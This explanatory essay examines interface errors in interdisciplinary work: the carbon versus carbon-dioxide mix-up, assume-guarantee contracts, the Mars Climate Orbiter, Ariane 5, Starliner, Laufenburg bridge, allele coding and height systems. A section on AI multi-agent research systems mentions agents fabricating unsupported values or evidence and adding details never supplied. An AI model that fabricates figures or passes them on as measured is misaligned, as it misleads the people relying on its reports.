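# Errors at the interfaces between disciplines in AI-produced interdisciplinary work

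## What an interface error is

An interface error is a mistake in how two parts of a piece of work fit together. It can exist even when each part is correct on its own, so it is hard to find by having a specialist check one part. Engineers have long known about such errors, and the most famous case is probably the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a mix of metric and imperial units. Interdisciplinary research can have them too, because it uses results from one field as inputs to the next. AI systems can now write all the parts of such research.

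Suppose a climate scientist reports that a factory emits 10 tonnes of carbon. An economist takes the 10, applies a price of 100 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, and gets a cost of 1,000 dollars. The scientist measured properly, the price is right, and 10 times 100 is indeed 1,000. But a carbon atom has a mass of 12 atomic units, while a molecule of carbon dioxide, with two oxygen atoms of 16 each, has a mass of 44. Every tonne of carbon therefore leaves the chimney as 44/12, or about 3.67, tonnes of carbon dioxide. The calculation should run:

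10 × 44/12 ≈ 36.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide

36.7 × 100 dollars ≈ 3,670 dollars

The economist's figure is too low by a factor of 3.67, and both experts can defend their own step.

Confusing carbon with carbon dioxide is a common mistake. The Open University tells its students always to check whether an emissions total is in carbon, carbon dioxide or "CO2e" (carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect). ThinkProgress traced the confusion to the habits of different professions. Scientists usually count carbon because they study the carbon cycle, and governments usually follow them, while businesses and the public count the carbon dioxide emitted. Each habit makes sense in its own setting. The same confusion can affect prices, since 30 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide is the same price as 110 dollars per ton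 of carbon.

### Requirements, promises and the condition for a sound interface

*Interface Management for a NASA Flight Project using Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Vipavetz, Price and colleagues, 2016) defines an interface as a common boundary where two systems interact, with a source, a destination and a means of interaction. In written work, an interface is the point where the output of one part becomes the input of another. In the carbon example, the source is the emissions estimate, the destination is the cost calculation, and the means might be a spreadsheet cell or a sentence in a draft. A handoff is the act of passing a value, a file or a claim across an interface.

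Interfaces come from the division of labour as much as from the subject matter. NASA's systems engineering guidance prescribes interface management for projects that divide work among government, contractors or distant technical teams, and notes that contractor arrangements partly determine where the interfaces are.

What would it take for an interface to be sound? The clearest answer comes from the theory of contracts in engineering. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, had in mind industries such as car-making and aerospace, where suppliers build subsystems separately and teams with different skills work on different aspects of one design. They attach to each component a pair (A, G). A is the requirement: what the component needs its input and surroundings to satisfy. G is the promise: what its maker states about its output,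 given that the requirement holds. (They call A the "assumption"; "guarantee" is another common name for G.) Both are sets of possible behaviours, and a component with behaviours M satisfies its contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

In words, whenever the requirement holds, the promise holds too. The formula is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of cases in which the requirement fails. In those cases, any behavior by the component satisfies the contract.

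Now put two parts in a row, and look only at the values that cross from the first to the second. If the first part has received sound input itself, the interface between them is sound when

G₁ ⊆ A₂.

The second part must be able to accept everything that the first part's promise allows. In the carbon example, the scientist promises that the number gives the mass of carbon in tonnes, but the economist requires it to give the mass of carbon dioxide in tonnes. The value 10 meets the promise but not the requirement, so the condition is false.

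Yet both parts still satisfy their contracts. The scientist promised a figure in tonnes of carbon and delivered one. The economist promised a correct cost for an input in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but received no such input, so the case lies in ¬A₂, which the economist's contract does not cover. The whole can therefore be wrong even when every part is correct. Inferring that the whole is correct also requires the premise that the requirements hold at each interface, and neither expert checks that premise by checking their own part.

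Benveniste and colleagues call components incompatible when, whatever the surroundings, at least one requirement fails. A figure marked "tonnes of carbon" is incompatible in this sense with a formula that takes tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the scientist writes only "10 tonnes", the diagnosis changes, because the promise no longer contradicts the requirement but doesn't show that it is met either. In the theory, a requirement that no partner's promise covers remains as a condition on the outside world. Here, somebody has to make sure that the tonnes are tonnes of carbon dioxide, and possibly nobody knows that this is necessary.

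It is also hard to say whose error this is, because any one of three repairs would fix it. The scientist could convert the emissions, the economist could restate the price as 367 dollars per tonne of carbon, or a third person could insert the factor 44/12 between them. Making two of these repairs at once would create a new error of the same size in the other direction. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) says contracts are attractive because one team can develop a component that satisfies its contract independently of the other teams. That independence depends on the quality of the contracts, and scientific papers rarely include one.

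Similarly, the safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) observe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components that are all working.

In software, the term "interface error" often has a wider meaning. In *Software Errors and Complexity*, Basili and Perricone (1982) sorted the errors in a satellite-planning program of about 90,000 lines, and classed as "interface" errors those involving structures that a module used but that lay outside its own environment. This was the largest of their five classes, with 39% of the classified errors. But their examples include a subroutine call that omits a necessary parameter, which is simply a mistake in the calling module. The 39% therefore includes errors in which one side was wrong on its own terms, and the share in which both sides were correct may have been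 much smaller.

### When one system writes every part

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given a request, it can produce prose, mathematics or code in the vocabulary of almost any field.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as code, search or simulators. Usage varies, and *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (2025) calls the definition "broad and evolving". *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an essay on AI in scientific discovery, says that agents work for longer and more autonomously than assistants. It describes agents as breaking an objective into smaller ones, and says they may use specialised sub-agents, though still under human supervision.

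*The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes Denario, a single system that covers many stages of research and many disciplines. It has separate modules for the idea, the literature, the methods, the analysis, the paper and the review, and it can run them in sequence from a description of some data to a finished draft. For some of this work, a planning stage splits the main task into sub-tasks and assigns an agent to each. A control agent then records when a sub-task is complete and moves on to the next. The developers had Denario draft papers in fields from neuroscience to planetary science, including one that applies methods from quantum physics and machine learning to astrophysical data, for which a human team would normally want several experts.

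The number of handoffs can be large. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system whose data-analysis agent and literature-search agent share information through a common store, the "world model". On average, the system executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers per run. NASA's guidance describes a working group, with technical members from both sides, for the interfaces of a single project, but nobody would ask a colleague from each field to inspect every value that passes between the two agents.

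None of this shows that AI systems make more interface errors than people do. They might make fewer, since a model trained on both climate science and economics could detect the missing factor of 44/12 sooner than two experts who have never read each other's journals. Direct measurements are scarce, and existing audits of AI-written papers mostly cover other faults.

In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a "handoff problem" is a failure to transfer control or responsibility for a task. In one bug report, the receiving agent got no task because the software added the user's message to the history too late. The carbon example is not a handoff problem in this sense, because the 10 arrives exactly as sent.

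*Maat* (Elina, 2026) gives an example closer to the sense that matters for research. In her demonstration, a pricing agent passes on a discount of 40% where the governing contract permits 10%. The value is well formed and the arithmetic is right, so the invoice goes out unless the discount is checked against the contract. Elina works for the company behind the checking software and built the case to illustrate it, so the case shows that such a handoff can fail silently, without any error message or warning, but not how often this happens.

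### Errors that travel and values that nobody measured

Many wrong results cross an interface without being interface errors. Suppose the scientist overlooks one boiler and reports 8 tonnes of carbon instead of 10, and the economist then converts to carbon dioxide and multiplies correctly. The cost is wrong, but the mistake is entirely in the emissions estimate, where another climate scientist could find it. *AgentAsk* (2025) describes this pattern among agents as "signal corruption", in which a distorted intermediate result enters the chain and later steps reuse it as truth.

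*AgentAsk* counts unit mistakes among its examples, but a unit mistake can be either an interface error or an ordinary error that gets passed on. If the scientist adds kilograms to tonnes within the estimate, the error is ordinary. It is an interface error only if the value was true, under its own stated or customary meaning, when it left the first part.

A fabricated value is a different kind of failure. The "10 tonnes" has no measurement or calculation behind it, because a language model produced a plausible number. Asking for the source exposes the fabrication, whereas in the carbon example the same question would only confirm the 10, which has a real source. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has one label for weak, fabricated or unsupported evidence, which applied to 567 traces (records of what the agents did). It has another for misread tool output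 and a third for errors in arithmetic, rounding and units. The definition of the third label does not separate a mistake within one agent's calculation from a mismatch between two agents, so its count could not be used to count interface errors.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) draws a related distinction from experiments in which language models had to pool what they knew. Some failures were "sourcing errors", which are well-formed claims with invented content. Others were "silences", in which every utterance was fine but a question was missing. The carbon example is a silence because nobody asked "tonnes of what?"

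The distinction between fabrication and an interface error is sometimes unclear. Suppose an agent receives the figure "10 tonnes" without a label and adds "of carbon dioxide". The agent has fabricated a detail that the scientist never gave, and the interface error follows from that.

Sometimes an interface error is visible in the combined result. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) combined probability estimates from different language models, and in one of its worst cases one model gave a claim 0.84 while another gave its negation 0.89. Each number is a valid probability on its own, but the two add up to 1.73 when they should add up to 1. A simple rule catches this error, but no such rule catches the one behind 10 × 100 = 1,000, because the arithmetic is correct.

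### Kinds of mismatch

Fields can disagree about more than what to weigh. *Aïra* (Mirji, Degbotse and colleagues, 2026), a vision paper that proposes an AI assistant for interdisciplinary teams, lists terms that change meaning between fields, unstated assumptions and differing standards of evidence. It doesn't measure any of these, but the list is a sensible guide to where requirements and promises fail to match. Five kinds of mismatch matter most for values that pass from one part of a study to another. The examples are all variations on the factory case.

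| Kind | What the two parts disagree about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The scale of measurement | The emissions are in tonnes of 1,000 kg, the price is per US short ton of about 907 kg |
| Conventions | A choice that a field makes and rarely states, such as a sign, a zero point, a reference group or an order of indices | One part counts carbon that leaves the air as positive, the other as negative |
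| Definitions | What a shared word covers | "Emissions" include those from purchased electricity in one part only |
| Assumptions | The conditions under which a result holds | The estimate holds for a factory at full load, the cost model applies it to a year at half load |
| Uncertainty | How far a value might be off | "10 tonnes, plus or minus 4" arrives as "10 tonnes" |

The kinds overlap, and the carbon example is hard to place. The Open University refers to "units of C, CO2 or CO2e", but strictly both figures are in tonnes, of different substances. The mismatch is therefore at least as much one of definition as of units. This matters in practice because a program that compares only units would multiply tonnes by dollars per tonne, get dollars, and report no error.

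## Interface failures in spacecraft and software

Spacecraft failures are useful for studying interface errors because separate companies and teams build and fly spacecraft, and an inquiry often follows a failure. The inquiries into the failures below describe events in enough detail to show which value crossed the interface, what each side took it to mean, and why nobody noticed the mismatch in time.

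### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite for Mars, on 11 December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, while it was entering orbit. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, the contractor, operated the spacecraft from Denver. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA centre, handled navigation, working out where the spacecraft was and where it was heading. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the root cause was that a program on the ground used the wrong unit.

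The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, flywheels that absorb unwanted rotation. Sunlight pressing on the solar array kept adding rotation, so small thrusters had to fire periodically to let the wheels slow down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, and the navigators had to know by how much. After a firing, the spacecraft sent data to Earth, where a program called SM_FORCES ("small forces") calculated the thrusters' impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file that the navigators' software used as input.

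The interface specification required the impulse in newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES gave it in pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons. Suppose that a firing delivered an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds (an invented figure):

true impulse = 10 × 4.45 = 44.5 newton-seconds

value in the file = 10

impulse used in navigation = 10 newton-seconds

The navigators therefore underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. Each side's figure was right in its own unit, as with the tonnes of carbon.

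Unlike in the carbon example, where nobody had written anything down, a correct specification existed here, and SM_FORCES violated that written contract. The most famous interface error was therefore also an error within a single program. Someone who knew nothing about navigation could have found it by comparing the program's output with the specification. The board concluded that the program's developers needed more training in using the specification, and it saw no sign that anyone had completed an end-to-end test of the program.

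The error stayed hidden for nine months partly because nobody used the files for the first four. The files had format errors and faulty data about the spacecraft's orientation, so the navigators relied on emails from the contractor to tell them when a firing was happening, and estimated the effects themselves. They couldn't begin using the corrected files until April 1999. Within a week it was apparent that the files understated the effects of the firings, and the team then had more than five months to find the cause.

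The geometry made this harder. Navigators measure a spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift, the change in the frequency of its radio signal, and this shows only motion along the line between the spacecraft and Earth. If a firing changes the velocity by Δv at an angle θ to that line, the Doppler shift reveals only Δv cos θ. With the wrong unit, the navigators' model left out

Δv × (1 − 1/4.45) ≈ 0.78 Δv

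and the part of this that they could see was 0.78 Δv cos θ. At an angle of 80 degrees, for example, that is about 0.13 Δv, or a sixth of the error. The board gives no exact angle, but it reports that most of the thrust was perpendicular to the line of sight. Most of the thrust was also perpendicular to the flight path, and the unmodelled part brought the spacecraft closer to Mars than the navigators estimated. They did detect a small discrepancy along the line of sight, but did not fully understand its significance.

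The firings were also 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators expected. They had assumed that the orbiter closely resembled Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with a symmetrical solar array. The orbiter's array was asymmetrical, so sunlight added rotation much faster. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect, but they dropped the plan after later studies indicated it was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators. This mismatch in assumptions was separate from the mismatch in units, but it multiplied the number of times the unit error entered the trajectory calculations.

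The spacecraft's own computer calculated the velocity changes correctly, in metric units, and routinely sent them to Earth, but the navigators learned of this only long after launch. The board thought that comparing these data with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem.

By September the discrepancies were large. The team carried out the last planned course correction on 15 September, and the estimates of the closest approach kept falling afterward.

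| Estimate or limit | Altitude of closest approach |
|---|---|
| Target of the last planned correction | 226 km |
| Navigators' estimates during the following week | 150 to 170 km |
| Estimate about one hour before the engine burn | as low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude that the team considered survivable | 80 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with the right unit | 57 km |

Shortly before arrival, the team discussed using an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit, but it had not done the analysis and tests that the manoeuvre required. The navigators had reported their concerns by email instead of through the formal anomaly procedure, and the spacecraft team did not understand those concerns. The navigators had joined shortly before launch and had attended neither of the main design reviews. On 27 September, four days after the loss, they consulted the spacecraft engineers about how each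 side modelled the velocity changes. The unit error was discovered two days later.

The same conversation in April would probably have saved the mission, though the engineers who talked in September knew that something had gone badly wrong, which surely helped them to look.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the loss to software that had worked on the previous rocket, Ariane 4. A written requirement would have helped the engineers only if it had covered the one quantity that mattered, which they had agreed to leave out.

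The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement so that a main computer can steer the engine nozzles. Before lift-off, part of this software aligns the system by working out which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the team could restart the countdown without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

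While it ran, the alignment software computed a quantity called the horizontal bias (BH), which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can be very large, into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot. The conversion works only if

−32,768 ≤ BH ≤ 32,767.

This is a requirement in the sense of the contract theory. Ariane 4 always met it because its horizontal velocity stayed low enough during those 40 seconds. On Ariane 5 the horizontal velocity built up five times faster, and BH exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The engineers had put the unit on a faster rocket, which enlarged G₁, the range of values that could arrive, but they had left the requirement A₂ unchanged, so G₁ ⊆ A₂ no longer held.

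The overflow caused an exception (an error that interrupts a program), and the specification required the unit to shut down after any exception. A backup unit ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The engineers had included the backup to protect against random hardware faults, and it gave no protection against a false assumption in the software both units ran.

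Another interface error followed. The failing unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed them as flight data and commanded a large correction for a deviation that had never occurred. The nozzles swung to their extreme positions, the rocket turned sharply into the airflow, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an overflow and had protected four of them. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity and partly because they reasoned that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several contractual levels made that decision together. But the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to test the reasoning. It also found no direct reference to the justification in the source code,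 so an outside reviewer could hardly have questioned it.

The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit with the movements of an Ariane 5 flight. Its tests were otherwise rigorous and in some respects went beyond what Ariane 5 demanded. According to the board, simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have been enough to expose the failure.

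Tests of the whole flight control system were the other chance to find the fault. Engineers simulated many complete flights with much of the real equipment connected, but they replaced the two inertial units with software models. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992 because the units had already passed their own tests, the test signals would not be precise enough, only a model could simulate certain failures, and the unit and the simulation ran at different speeds. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for Ariane 5. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's real software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

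A software model of a unit includes the behaviour its makers know about, and a simulation built on it can show only that the rest of the system works with that behaviour. Nobody had foreseen the behaviour that caused the shutdown, so a more precise model would probably have made no difference unless it also included the conversion. Reviews didn't help either, although all the major partners and some external experts took part. The board counted the review process as a contributory factor.

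### Starliner's mission clock

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first orbital test flight in December 2019, without a crew. It launched on an Atlas V rocket from another company, United Launch Alliance (ULA). After separating from the rocket, the capsule was to manoeuvre at set times on a mission clock, which took its starting value from the rocket.

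Starliner synchronised its clock with the rocket before the terminal count, the last phase of the countdown, according to a NASA update on the investigation. The rocket sets the correct launch time only when the terminal count begins, so the capsule's clock was about 11 hours off. The thrusters did not fire for the burn that should have put the capsule on course for the space station, and it returned to Earth without docking.

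NASA rightly attributes this to a coding error, since Boeing's software took the value at the wrong moment. Nothing in NASA's account suggests a fault in the rocket. The field's status changes when the terminal count begins, so the requirement has to specify when the value is valid. Checking the unit or format would not have caught the problem.

Boeing and ULA did test the two systems together, but only up to the separation of the capsule. Boeing sent electronics with Starliner's flight software to ULA in Denver, where engineers simulated the launch to that point. The Boeing manager John Mulholland said in Aerospace America that if they had continued to the first burn, they would have seen the capsule miss it. His team had preferred to test the mission in several chunks. Mulholland denied that anyone had consciously taken a shortcut and said that the approach was not unique to Boeing. He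 may well be right, but this makes the case more worrying, because it is natural to end a test where one company's job ends.

Boeing promised to simulate every later flight from launch to docking and from undocking to landing. NASA decided to review the existing interface documents to make sure it understood "where the definitive data sources are" for each interface between subsystems.

### How common such faults are

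We cannot estimate from accidents how often interfaces fail, because nobody investigates the flights on which every value happened to fit. Counts of software faults are better, although each has a limitation that affects how far it applies to research.

The best-known study of interface failures in spacecraft software is probably Lutz's *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (1993). Lutz analysed 387 errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft software, and classed 209 of them as safety-related, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. She traced each error from the fault in the program back to the human mistake behind it, and then to the flaw in the way the project worked.

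Software that was present but did not do what the requirements demanded was the largest group of safety-related faults, making up 52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. The remaining half or so included omitted operations, wrong limit values and interface faults, which Lutz defined as incorrect interactions with other parts of the system. A textbook, Packt's *Real-World Interfacing*, credits Lutz with a figure of 44%, but this combines misunderstood interface requirements with a lack of detailed requirements for robustness, so it does not give the share of interface faults either.

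Lutz found that safety-related interface faults came overwhelmingly from errors of communication between a development team and others, often between software developers and systems engineers, and seldom from errors within a team. The other kinds of fault came mainly from misunderstood requirements. She traced the interface faults to interface specifications that nobody had documented or passed on, hardware whose behaviour nobody had described, and poor communication between hardware and software teams. She recommended that projects keep teams communicating when they divide up responsibility, and that teams talk to each other informally. Mars Climate Orbiter, launched five years after her paper, fits her description rather well.

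Dewayne Perry and Michael Evangelist found that 68% of the faults in one large software system were interface faults. They first reported on the system's faults in 1985 and completed the analysis in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*. *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) gives the 68% figure and compares it with the 39% that Basili and Perricone had found in their satellite-planning program.

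One figure may be so much higher than the other because the systems differ, and the definitions may differ too. Perry and Stieg complain that some earlier studies took "a relatively narrow view of interface faults". They also say that one of the main purposes of the work by Perry and Evangelist was to show the importance of software tools that manage interfaces. Researchers with that purpose have a reason to define interface faults broadly, though this doesn't make the 68% wrong. The 68% also describes a single system, so it would be a mistake to repeat it as the share of software faults in general.

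A result from Perry and Stieg's survey that gets less attention is that 15.9% of the problem reports testers filed for one release of a very large system involved no fault. The person filing the report had misunderstood an interface, a function or something similar, which Perry and Stieg attribute largely to informal and outdated documentation. A count of reports would not include cases where somebody misunderstood an interface and saw no problem.

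Other studies support the same conclusion less precisely. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) covers about 700 errors in four commercial products for measurement and control, and identifies four major error mechanisms. Two involve misunderstood specifications of hardware and software interfaces, and the other two involve misunderstood functions. The two interface mechanisms did not necessarily cause half of the errors. NASA (2013) describes an internal review in which engineers traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of "a function or interface" rather than to coding errors. This account does not separate function problems from interface problems.

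The 68% and the 39% concern interfaces between parts of a program, which are not necessarily interfaces between disciplines, since two programmers with the same training could have written both sides of many of them. Lutz's findings are more relevant because software developers, systems engineers and hardware engineers differ in training and in their place on the project. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) is more relevant still. It covers 55 spaceflight incidents and places only 18% of them within the software discipline itself. But an incident outside the software discipline may be a mistake within some other discipline, so the remaining 82% cannot count as errors between disciplines. None of these percentages can serve as an estimate for interdisciplinary research, whether people or AI systems write it.

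### What the cases have in common

Hindsight and uneven reporting can distort comparisons between accidents. Investigators who know what went wrong can easily name the test that would have caught it, but the engineers had to choose among thousands of possible tests. Leveson looked for factors common to several spacecraft accidents and found that some reports implicated the software without examining how it was developed.

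In all three cases, the missing test was to connect both real parts, give them realistic input, and continue until the receiving part had used the value. For the orbiter, this meant sending a known impulse through the ground software and into the trajectory calculation. For Ariane, it meant running the real unit on the new trajectory, and for Starliner, simulating a few more steps after separation. Each time, the engineers stopped testing either at the edge of one team's responsibility or at a model that stood in for the other part. Whether the same remedy suits AI-written research is covered in the discussion of end-to-end tests.

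A written specification protects an interface only if it includes the condition that matters and somebody checks the actual values against it. The orbiter had a correct specification, but it did not prevent the failure because nobody compared the file with it. Ariane's specification left out the new trajectory, so the supplier, who followed it faithfully, had no reason to test for it.

Perhaps the most important similarity is that each project already had the missing information. The orbiter was transmitting correct velocity data, the Ariane partners had the new rocket's trajectory, and the countdown sequence of Starliner's rocket determined when the spacecraft could rely on the rocket's clock. Preventing the failures required no new measurement or theory, but someone had to know that one team's work depended on a fact another team held, and nobody in any of the three projects was specifically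 responsible for knowing this.

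## Mismatched units, conventions and definitions

Some mismatches between two parts of a calculation show up in the formulas, so a reader can find them without knowing where the numbers came from. Physicists and engineers check for these with dimensional analysis, which takes a few minutes with pen and paper. However, dimensional analysis would not have caught the errors in the carbon calculation or in the thruster data of Mars Climate Orbiter.

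### What dimensional analysis detects

Every physical quantity has a dimension, which specifies what kind of quantity it is. Physicists write the dimension as a product of powers of a few base quantities, chiefly mass (M), length (L) and time (T). The other base quantities are electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity. Speed is length divided by time, so its dimension is L T⁻¹. Acceleration has the dimension L T⁻², and force, which is mass times acceleration, has the dimension M L T⁻². It makes sense to add, subtract or equate two quantities only if they have the same dimension.

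Suppose someone wants the distance d that a dropped stone falls in a time t, and remembers the formula as d = ½gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The two sides have these dimensions:

left: L

right: L T⁻² × T = L T⁻¹

The right side is a speed, so the formula is wrong whatever the values of g and t. The correct formula, d = ½gt², has consistent dimensions because L T⁻² × T² = L.

But d = gt² also passes the dimensional check, and it gives twice the true distance. The check cannot detect the missing ½ because a pure number has no dimension. Many mismatches at interfaces amount to a missing pure number, as in the orbiter's thruster data and the carbon calculation. A reversed sign also passes, because it only multiplies the quantity by −1. So does a shifted zero point, because the added constant has the same dimension as the quantity. The check also cannot distinguish different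 quantities that share a dimension, such as torque and energy.

Checking units as well as dimensions catches more errors. If a file contains "330 cm" and the formula requires metres, a program can convert the value or raise an error, and some programming languages do this automatically. The program can't do either if the file contains only "330" with no unit recorded. A unit check also misses the error when both parts of the work use metres but measure from different zero points.

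| Mismatch | Example | Do the dimensions differ? | Do the recorded units differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of quantity | A speed where the formula needs a distance | Yes | Yes |
| Unit | Centimetres where the formula needs metres | No | Yes |
| Sign or zero point | A height above a different sea | No | Usually not |
| Definition | Carbon where the formula needs carbon dioxide | Usually not | Usually not |

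There are exceptions in the last two rows. Degrees Celsius and kelvins have different zero points, and the reader can tell from the unit's name which one applies. Definitions can also differ in dimension. Climate scientists use "sensitivity" to mean the warming, in degrees, that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, while doctors use it to mean the proportion of ill people whom a test detects. Substituting one for the other would soon produce a nonsensical unit, so the dangerous cases are those in which both fields use the same word and the same unit.

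### The bridge at Laufenburg

Laufenburg is a town on the Rhine, half in Switzerland and half in Germany. *Laufenburg, eine geteilte Stadt, die zusammengehört* (2016), an article in the Swiss local-government magazine *Schweizer Gemeinde*, reports that the managers of a new bridge there found in a last routine check before Christmas 2003 that the German and Swiss parts differed in height by 54 centimetres. The builders had already concreted two sections.

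Both countries give heights in metres above sea level, but Germany measures from the North Sea and Switzerland from the Mediterranean. According to the magazine, the two zero levels differ by 27 centimetres. It attributes the gap to a correction made in the wrong direction, presumably because somebody had turned a plus into a minus.

The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. A point near Laufenburg has a larger number in the Swiss system than in the German one. Suppose that the deck should lie at 310.00 m in Swiss heights (an invented figure). The German part then needs this target:

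310.00 − 0.27 = 309.73 m in German heights

With the wrong sign, the target becomes

310.00 + 0.27 = 310.27 m in German heights,

which is 310.27 + 0.27 = 310.54 m in Swiss heights. The German part ends up 54 centimetres too high, twice the difference between the two systems.

The Local's *The bridges of a meddlesome canton* (2010) gives another cause, that the Germans did not know the Swiss were using the Mediterranean, but this is harder to reconcile with the size of the gap. If nobody had known about the difference, nobody would have corrected for it, and the German part would have been 27 centimetres too high. The gap was exactly twice that, which fits a reversed correction much better. The direction fits too, since The Local reports that the builders had to lower the German side. The sign error is still an inference, as the magazine's "presumably" indicates, but it is probably right.

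If so, the people involved had noticed the mismatch, knew its size and set out to correct it. They lacked only a clear statement of the direction of the correction. An engineer can't tell from "The systems differ by 27 centimetres" whether to add or subtract. Germany's Federal Agency for Cartography and Geodesy (BKG) publishes a map of such differences, *Height differences between the official height systems along the borders*. Its caption explains that adding the value to the height in the first country gives the height in the second.

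Neither zero level is more correct. BKG's *The projects “D-A-CH Geoid” and “European Alps Geoid”* explains that the average sea level differs from coast to coast, even over long periods, and that each country ties its measurements to a tide gauge that suits its location. Belgium uses the lowest tide instead of the mean level. The Zugspitze, on the border between Germany and Austria, therefore has two heights, 2,962.08 m in the German system and 2,962.33 m in the Austrian one. BKG puts the difference between the current German and Swiss systems near Laufenburg at 31 centimetres, not the magazine's 27. The value depends on the place and changed slightly when Germany revised its system in the early 1990s, so an engineer who remembers the right sign can still apply an outdated number.

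The two halves of a bridge have to meet, so a difference of half a metre was bound to become obvious, an advantage most researchers don't have. The bridge opened in December 2004 with a roadway that rises slightly towards the middle.

### Allele coding in genetic studies

Genetics has a convention that can reverse a sign in much the same way, but the result may look like an ordinary scientific finding.

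At many positions in human DNA, some people carry one chemical letter, such as A, where others carry another, such as G. Geneticists call these alternatives alleles. People have two copies of most positions, one from each parent, so a dataset can record a person's count of one allele as 0, 1 or 2. Either allele can be counted, but someone has to choose which.

Suppose that a first study counts A. It finds that average blood pressure y, in millimetres of mercury, depends on the number x of copies of A as follows (the figures are invented):

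y = 120 + 0.5x

A second study counts G. A person with x copies of A has z = 2 − x copies of G, so exactly the same finding becomes

y = 120 + 0.5(2 − z) = 121 − 0.5z.

One study reports that a genetic variant has an effect of +0.5 on blood pressure per copy, and a second reports an effect of −0.5 per copy. The results agree perfectly because the studies counted different alleles of the variant. But an analyst who averages the two effects without checking which allele each study counted will get zero, and will naturally conclude that the variant has no effect on blood pressure. Larger studies would only make the zero look more precise. Checking dimensions and units would not reveal the error, because they are the same in both studies.

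The same mistake can affect predictions for individual patients. A genetic risk score multiplies each variant's effect by the number of copies a person has, then adds up the products. If the effects come from the first study and the copies from a dataset that counts G, a person with two copies of A contributes 0.5 × 0 = 0 at this position instead of 0.5 × 2 = 1. A person with no copies of A contributes 1 instead of 0, so this variant ranks people in reverse. Somebody would probably notice if every variant were reversed, because the score would predict the opposite of the truth. If only a tenth of them were, the score would predict slightly less well than expected, which could have many other causes.

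A careful analyst compares the letters in the two datasets and changes the sign of the effect where the counted alleles differ. This works for an A/G variant but can fail for others, because a laboratory may report the letters from either of DNA's two strands. A always sits opposite T, and C opposite G, so an A/G variant becomes T/C on the other strand. A program can detect that change because the letters are different. An A/T variant becomes T/A, which has the same two letters, so A can be listed as the counted allele in both datasets even when they count opposite alleles.

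The frequency of the allele often shows whether two laboratories used the same strand. If A makes up 20% of the copies in one dataset and 80% in the other, the laboratories probably used different strands, unless the two populations really are that different. If A makes up about half of the copies in both, the frequency can't distinguish the strands, and the analyst has to find out which strand each laboratory used or leave the variant out. A label that names the counted allele is therefore enough for most variants but not for these, and the label doesn't show when it is insufficient.

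### Several quantities called "height"

At Laufenburg, both sides at least meant height above a sea. Satellite receivers measure something else. A receiver that uses GPS finds its height above an ellipsoid, a smooth geometric figure that approximates the shape of the Earth. Heights above sea level depend on the gravity field instead, and their reference surface is an imaginary calm ocean that continues under the land. BKG's *Online height transformation in the border areas of Germany, Austria and Switzerland* links the two with the formula

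h = H + U,

where h is the height above the ellipsoid, H is the height above sea level, and U is the distance between the two reference surfaces at that place.

In another invented example, U is 48 m. A satellite specialist reports the height of a house as 348 m above the ellipsoid, and a hydrologist expects a flood to reach 305 m above sea level. Both experts are correct, and both write "height" and "m". If the hydrologist simply compares the two numbers, the house appears to be 43 m above the water. But its height above sea level is 348 − 48 = 300 m, so the flood would cover the ground there by 5 m.

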